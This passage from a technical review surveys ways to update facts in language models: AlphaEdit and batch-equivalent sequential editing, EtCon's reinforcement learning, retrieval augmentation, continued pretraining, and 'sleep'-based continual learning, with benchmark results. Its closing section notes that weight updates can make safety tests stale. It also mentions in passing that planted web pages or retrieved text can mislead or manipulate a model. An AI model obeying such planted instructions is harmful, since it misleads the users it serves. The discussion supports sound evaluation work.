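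AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each change to directions in which the old keys are zero. Suppose each key has three numbers, and the third is zero in every old key. AlphaEdit makes the change respond only to the third number, so the outputs for the old keys stay exactly the same. It does this by multiplying the change by a projection matrix P, which removes any component along the old keys. In a real model, the old keys are nonzero in almost every direction, so the method uses directions in which they are close to zero. It also includes the keys of past edits in the calculation, which partly protects those edits from later ones.

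However, free directions are limited, and each edit uses up some of them. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It can fail sooner on other models. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that 1,000 QAEdit edits with AlphaEdit reduced reliability to zero on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's score on C-Eval, a set of four-option exam questions, fell from 79.5% to 23.0%, slightly worse than guessing. Its score on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 50.1%, presumably because about half of the questions have no answer and a broken model gets credit for not giving one.

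### Making sequential edits match a batch

Liu, Liu and colleagues asked how large the edited weights can become in the worst case. The answer depends on how a method treats past edits:

- If it ignores them, as ROME and MEMIT do, the bound grows in proportion to the number of edits.
- If it includes their keys in the calculation, as AlphaEdit does, the bound grows with the logarithm of that number.
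- If it reproduces what a single batch edit would have done, the bound stays constant.

A simplified version of their example has a layer with one weight, where C is 1, every key is 1, and every edit requires a correction of 1. A method that ignores past keys adds 1/2 each time, so after 10,000 edits the weight has grown by 5,000. Including past keys shrinks the t-th addition to 1/(t + 1) and the total to about 8.8. The batch solution after t edits is t/(t + 1), which never exceeds 1.

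To match the batch solution, the method measures every error against the original weights and subtracts whatever earlier edits already contribute for the new key. It stores two running totals instead of a list of past edits. A starts as a multiple of C and gains kkᵀ with each edit, while B gains rkᵀ, where r is the error for the new fact. The total change to the weights is always BA⁻¹. Because of rounding errors, a faster version that updates the previous result instead of recomputing it from the totals reached only 81.2% success after 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 91.3% for the exact version.

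The exact version gave these scores on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Dataset | Edits | Success | Generality | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| zsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| zsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

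The method largely repairs collapse. General knowledge barely declined over the last 9,000 edits, and the model retained more than 90% of the new facts. The locality of 8.8 is low, but the realistic baseline is about 21 rather than 100. On Llama-3, even methods that leave the original weights alone score only about 21, and the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scores 20.8.

A more serious weakness is that many edits don't carry over to reworded prompts. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the model gave the new answer to only about half of the rewordings. It did much better on zsRE, perhaps because the rewordings are easier, or because zsRE's new answers are true while CounterFact's contradict what the model has learned. The experiments didn't test whether the model could work out the consequences of an edit, and Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that edits of this kind often change a model's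 output without letting it reason from the new fact.

The method also can't do better than the batch edit it reproduces. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to write 1,000 QAEdit facts into Llama-3-8B in one batch, reliability was below 30% under their realistic test. The mathematical guarantee covers edits to a single layer, or to several layers treated independently, but not MEMIT's original procedure, in which each layer makes up for what earlier layers missed. The method's scores with that procedure were still close to those of batch editing.

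*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to avoid collapse. RLEdit and UltraEdit rescale each edit using running averages from all the edits so far, and Ma and colleagues found that early edits then make later ones more successful. Both methods remained usable over 20,000 edits in batches of 100 in their experiments. But both barely changed the model's choices in Gu and colleagues' test, so they may be stable partly because their edits are superficial.

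### Reinforcement learning after the edit

EtCon deals with the gap between what a model produces under teacher forcing and what it writes on its own. In the first of its two stages, the model writes out its reasoning for a question, a program replaces the final answer with the new fact, and fine-tuning trains a few feed-forward layers on the result. Training stops raising a token's probability once it has risen enough, which limits the damage to other knowledge.

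In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several complete answers to each question, and a program scores them for correctness, format, consistency and the absence of extra text. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers in each group more likely. Scoring for consistency and for the absence of extra text turned out to be necessary. Without the penalty for extra text, the model learned to state both the old fact and the new one.

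Li and colleagues made 1,000 sequential edits, let the models answer freely, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. The last column shows the most reliable of the other methods they tested.

| Model and dataset | Reliability | Generalization | Locality (unedited model) | Best other reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 73.5 | 63.1 | 30.2 (38.6) | 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 67.1 | 53.4 | 24.2 (31.8) | 61.0 |
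| Llama-3-8B, QAEdit | 70.7 | 62.7 | 33.6 (44.3) | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 69.4 | 60.8 | 24.4 (28.5) | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 59.6 | 43.2 | 29.7 (36.9) | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAEdit | 75.1 | 63.0 | 32.3 (36.2) | 14.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning. On CounterFact, Llama-3 scored only 3.3% for reliability after the first stage alone. On zsRE, adding the second stage to AlphaEdit raised reliability from 18.7% to 50.4%, but adding it to an unedited model raised reliability only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Ordinary edits therefore seem to leave something in the weights that the model rarely uses but that reinforcement learning can bring out. Reinforcement learning can't repair a model that has already collapsed, and reliability still declines as edits accumulate, falling on zsRE from 73.5% to 58.2% by 3,000 edits.

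Edited models still do poorly on questions that depend on the consequences of an edit. On MQuAKE, the EtCon model gave the edited fact 54.1% of the time but correctly answered only 24.2% of two-step questions and 14.6% of three-step ones. The unedited model had answered 69.1% and 36.2% of these correctly using the old facts. AlphaEdit scored 13.9% and 11.3%, and MEMIT about 1% on both. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding correct multi-step answers during reinforcement learning, but someone would presumably have to work out each edit's consequences beforehand.

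## Retrieval and further training as alternatives

Retrieval augmentation leaves the model's weights unchanged and supplies the new fact with each question. Further training changes the weights by training the model on text containing the fact, while editing calculates an adjustment to a few layers. In a comparison based on half a million real changes, retrieval and further training both did better than editing.

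### How retrieval works

To answer a question about Eastmere's mayor, a retrieval system goes through four steps:

1. **Index.** Beforehand, a program cuts the documents into short passages. A small separate model turns each passage into a vector, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors.
2. **Search.** When the question arrives, the small model turns it into a vector q. The program compares q with each passage's vector d, often by the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖), and picks the passages with the highest scores.
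3. **Prompt.** The program places those passages in front of the question.
4. **Answer.** The language model continues the whole text. If a passage reports that Okafor took office on Monday, "Okafor" becomes the likely answer.

Chatbots that search the web use a search engine for the first two steps, and the language model often decides whether to search and what to search for.

The experiment with world leaders that Kaddour and colleagues describe comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave the method its name. The researchers built one index from the December 2016 version of Wikipedia and another from the December 2018 version. They asked the same model about 82 positions, such as president of Peru, whose holders had changed between those dates.

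| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were the same in all four cases, so swapping the index was enough to update most answers. Even with the right index, the model got about three in ten answers wrong.

### Retrieval compared with editing

Ren and colleagues compared editing methods with SCR (selective contextual reasoning), which stores new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. Three of the five researchers had proposed SCR a year earlier. The table shows results on zsRE after sequential edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. GRACE stores edits outside the original weights.

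| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.2 |

Locality usually measures how often a model's answers match those of the unedited model, so the unedited model should score 100. This test seems to count correct answers instead, so SCR's 15.5 is as good as the original model's score. SCR scored far higher than AlphaEdit on the other three measures, including portability, where AlphaEdit barely improved on the unedited model.

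AlphaEdit did better on the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging 35.5. Ren and colleagues read individual answers and found that an edited reasoning model could produce the right next word and then recall the outdated fact as it reasoned. SCR adds facts quickly, but every answer takes longer because the system has to search and the model has to read a longer prompt.

Ren and colleagues also offer a theory of why small edits do so much damage. A layer's outputs vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. Over n inputs, the typical size of the output along direction k is σₖ/√n, where σₖ (a singular value) measures the spread in that direction. If an edit shifts the output by cₖ, the shift relative to the normal size is

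Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Suppose the typical size is 10 in a strong direction and 0.01 in a weak one. A shift of 0.05 is then 0.5% of the typical size in the strong direction but five times the typical size in the weak one. Real layers are far more uneven: in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 40 million times the smallest. The squared error that ROME and MEMIT minimize weights all output directions equally, so it doesn't protect the weak ones. If successive edits all push the same way, Rₖ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

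The theory doesn't establish that later layers use the weak directions for anything, and Ren and colleagues call a large Rₖ a structural risk, not proof of lost ability. For ROME and MEMIT, larger relative shifts went with lower reliability (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96). But shifts grow and reliability falls as edits accumulate, so the two would be correlated even if one didn't cause the other. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was only −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance.

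Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test using real changes in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared snapshots of Wikidata, a free database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-and-answer pairs. They used it to update five models with 7 or 8 billion weights in eight rounds. Performance with ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE, which stores edits in added weights, did no better than the unedited model by the 10,000th edit.

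With retrieval, the model answered the edit questions almost perfectly. It also correctly answered 78.6% of rewordings and 66.2% of versions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Retrieval at most doubled the answering time. But the memory contained the edit questions and their answers, so the system only had to find the same question. A real system has the harder task of finding the answer in an ordinary document.

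### Where retrieval fails

A model that decides for itself whether to search may choose not to, because nothing in its weights marks "Ruiz" as out of date. Searching before every answer would avoid this but make answers slower and more expensive.

The search can also return the wrong page. Vector similarity mostly reflects topic, not date, so an old profile of Mayor Ruiz matches the question about as well as a report of Okafor's victory. Models tend to base their answers on whatever text is retrieved. In the multiple-choice test by Gu and colleagues, a passage supporting the old answer shifted even the unedited model's choices toward it. A false page planted on the web could have the same effect.

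Questions that need two facts are harder still. For example, WikiBigEdit pairs the fact that podcasts are named after the iPod with the fact that Apple makes the iPod. A question about who makes the device podcasts are named after doesn't mention the iPod, so a search based on its wording can easily miss the second fact. In tests by Thede and colleagues, retrieval found both facts for only 10% of such questions. Even when it did, the models did little better than with one fact, and overall accuracy on these questions stayed close to that of the original models. Accuracy on rewordings from earlier rounds also fell as the memory filled with similar entries.

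Models sometimes fail to use the facts that retrieval gives them. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented plausible events for 2030 to 2035, such as a typhoon and a World Cup, and tested models on 542 facts about them. Methods that search a network of facts step by step averaged 17.1% accuracy, and the models declined to answer 72.5% of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute this both to failed searches and to models abstaining even when they had the relevant facts. Placing new facts in the prompt more directly raised accuracy to 63.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Methods of this kind scored 90.9% on questions about a single fact but only 32.7% on questions about an event's consequences.

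A model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the retrieved text, but this seems to be less common when the text is short and clear. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) prompted a small model with invented facts, most of which contradicted what it had learned. The model still answered 91% of questions about them acceptably, compared with 4% without the facts in its prompt.

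### Continued pretraining

Training on newer text removes the need to search, but it stores the new facts in the same weights as the old ones. Thede and colleagues tried this on WikiBigEdit using LoRA, which adds a pair of small matrices to a large one and trains only the small ones. This worked fairly well for about the first 100,000 updates, after which accuracy fell to its original level or lower. Averaging the newly trained matrices with the earlier ones after each round largely prevented the decline. With or without averaging, LoRA did better overall than the editing methods, and it didn't slow the model's answers.

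Continued pretraining uses ordinary documents instead of questions and answers. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They used either 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered educational text or 40 billion tokens of slightly lower quality. The test questions came from daily news published before and after the cutoff.

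They scored the answers by Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It averages separate scores for each possible answer, such as "true" and "false", so a model can't do well by always giving the most common one. On questions about events after the cutoff, the score rose by 0.043 on average, and five of the six models improved. On older questions it rose by 0.027. Average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model.

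Many individual answers changed in ways these averages don't show. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model newly got right (gained) or newly got wrong (lost).

| Model | Older events, true or false: gained / lost | Newer events, multiple choice: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 / 9.3 | 11.8 / 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 / 13.1 | 6.2 / 1.5 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 / 12.3 | 11.3 / 8.2 |
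| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 / 10.4 | 8.8 / 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 / 8.5 | 5.2 / 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 / 10.2 | 2.3 / 1.1 |

Across 191 comparisons covering different models, settings and question sets, each additional correct answer gained came with about 0.6 lost. Öncel and colleagues conclude that learning and forgetting are parts of the same process, because the changes that store a new fact also disturb old ones. But some of the losses may be noise. A model that guesses on a true-or-false question can easily switch from right to wrong without forgetting anything, which may be why the true-or-false figures are so much larger.

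The true-or-false results are also weak evidence of learning. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on these questions rose by 5.4 points for older events and 4.6 for newer ones, which could mean that the models simply got better at the format. The multiple-choice results are more convincing, because accuracy rose by 4.1 points for newer events and only 0.5 for older ones. Öncel and colleagues also tried several learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and reported the best one for each model, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

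All of the training ran on a single machine with eight processors, and in the two models checked, most of the benefit came in the first third of the run. The 40-billion-token collection was no better than the smaller one for two of three models. The best learning rate for news questions was about a tenth of the best rate for general tests, so a developer has to choose between them or compromise.

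### Writing facts one at a time

O'Neill and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of someone who needs to correct a few facts now. They trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that the metal zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. In one version, the model saw the same statement repeatedly in two formats. In the other, it saw 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences and contrasts with ordinary metals.

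After training on all twenty facts, the model given repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, while the model given varied examples correctly answered 46%. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Training on varied examples mainly protected the facts the model had learned earlier. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. When they taught the ten later facts as repeated statements, the model retained 8% to 9% accuracy on the first fact, however it had learned it, compared with 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. So if a developer teaches a model about Okafor with varied examples and then teaches it ten other facts as repeated statements, the model will probably stop naming Okafor.

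The lost facts still left traces in the model. For each fact, O'Neill and colleagues measured how much training had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and how much of that rise remained at the end. Among facts from the repeated-statement version for which the model failed every question, a median of 69% of the rise remained. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later, as if the model had recalled the wrong one. This suggests that the model still stored the lost facts but could no longer access them, although the researchers didn't show that the answers could be recovered.

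Even with varied examples, training on twenty facts reduced the model's accuracy on a small set of general questions from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the researchers put the facts in this damaged model's prompt, it correctly answered 77.4% of questions that required applying them or combining them with other knowledge. Without the facts in the prompt, models trained this way answered about 46% correctly.

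### Why the two results differ

Öncel and colleagues trained models on billions of tokens with little net forgetting, while twenty short lessons did serious damage in the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues. One likely reason is that the newer collections used by Öncel and colleagues overlapped with older text. Only 30% to 40% of their web addresses had never appeared in an earlier collection, and most of the rest were pages the crawler had visited before. Training therefore repeated old material alongside the new, whereas the short lessons contained invented facts with no old material to review.

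The updates also differed, because a long run on mixed documents moves the weights in a somewhat different direction at each step, while repeating one sentence moves them the same way every time. O'Neill and colleagues found that repetition moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, so part of the benefit of variety may come from smaller changes to the weights. The tests also differed in difficulty, since choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer.

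Neither study varied the amount of old text while keeping everything else the same, but Zheng and colleagues came close. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 false facts, and its accuracy on questions that the edits shouldn't affect fell from 54.1% to 10.0%. Adding examples of unaffected questions to the training brought accuracy back to 52.1%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as before. This supports the idea that including old material in training prevents much of the forgetting.

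The paper's own method, SYNAPSE, combines several of these ideas. A stronger model writes news articles and practice questions about each new event, and the smaller model trains on these together with general examples. Trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.7% on the 542 invented facts, ten points more than with the facts in its prompt. It did worse on simple questions, mostly because it got exact numbers, such as wind speeds, wrong. Adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt fixed this, so training and retrieval can work well together.

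### Models that keep learning

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B as facts changed between four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026. Retrieval was not among them. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, both on changed facts and on facts that had stayed the same:

- GEPA, which rewrites the model's standing instructions by trial and error, had the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 in the last round. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.
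- SDFT trains each new version to stay close to the previous version's answers. It still lost half its score on unchanged facts, which fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, was the only method that changed the weights without trading unchanged facts against changed ones.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning adapts best to changing facts, but GRPO's average gain on changed facts was only 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, in one fairly small model. Even GEPA scored low.

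In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a more ambitious design, in which a model alternates between taking in new material and periods of "sleep". Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Language Models Need Sleep*. The model has a chain of feed-forward blocks, some of which update their weights often and others rarely. Before a fast block updates and loses what it held, the sleep phase passes its contents on:

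1. The program calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block.
3. It trains only those new weights, so that the model with the update imitates the model without it.
4. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block.

In the next step, called "dreaming", the model writes its own practice text about the new material. The program trains copies of the model on different samples and rewards the model for writing the samples that improved a copy's performance.

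To test this on facts, Behrouz and colleagues trained models on 200 passages, then asked 974 questions about the passages without showing them. The original model scored 31.9%, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this only to 32.0%. SEAL, an earlier method that also has the model write its own training text, scored 43.2%, and the full sleep method scored 46.2%. Without dreaming, the sleep method scored 36.2%, so most of its gain comes from practice text. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied examples work better than bare statements.

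The model learned the passages, which came from a standard reading test, in one training run, so this test doesn't show whether the method can replace an old fact with a new one, or keep doing so for months. In a separate test, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages one after the other, and the version with the most sleep stages kept nearly all of its ability in both.

### Safety tests and changing weights

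Before release, a developer tests whether a model helps with dangerous requests or behaves deceptively. The results apply to the weights tested, so if the developer later changes those weights, even just to correct some mayors' names, the results are for a model that is no longer in use.

Small updates can have unintended effects. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on their invented events, the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined to answer fell from 81.0% to 69.0%. Its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 22.8% to 14.0%. Adding general examples to the training reversed both declines in this model, but only partly in OLMo-3-7B. These experiments didn't measure dangerous behavior, so they don't show that updates make models unsafe. The results of Öncel and colleagues are another reason for caution, because many answers can change while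 the average score stays stable, and a safety failure may appear in only a few answers.

Developers can test every new version of a model that changes every few months. Testing is much harder if the weights change every night, or if each customer's copy learns different things. Behrouz and colleagues want to replace the division between training and testing with a continuous cycle of waking and sleeping, which would leave no finished model to test. Developers would need checks quick enough to run after every update, or limits on what an update can change.

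A retrieved page can still mislead a model or contain instructions meant to manipulate it. But the weights remain the ones the developer tested, and an operator who finds a harmful page can delete it from the index. To undo a harmful change to the weights, the operator has to restore a saved copy, which also loses everything the model has learned since that copy was made.
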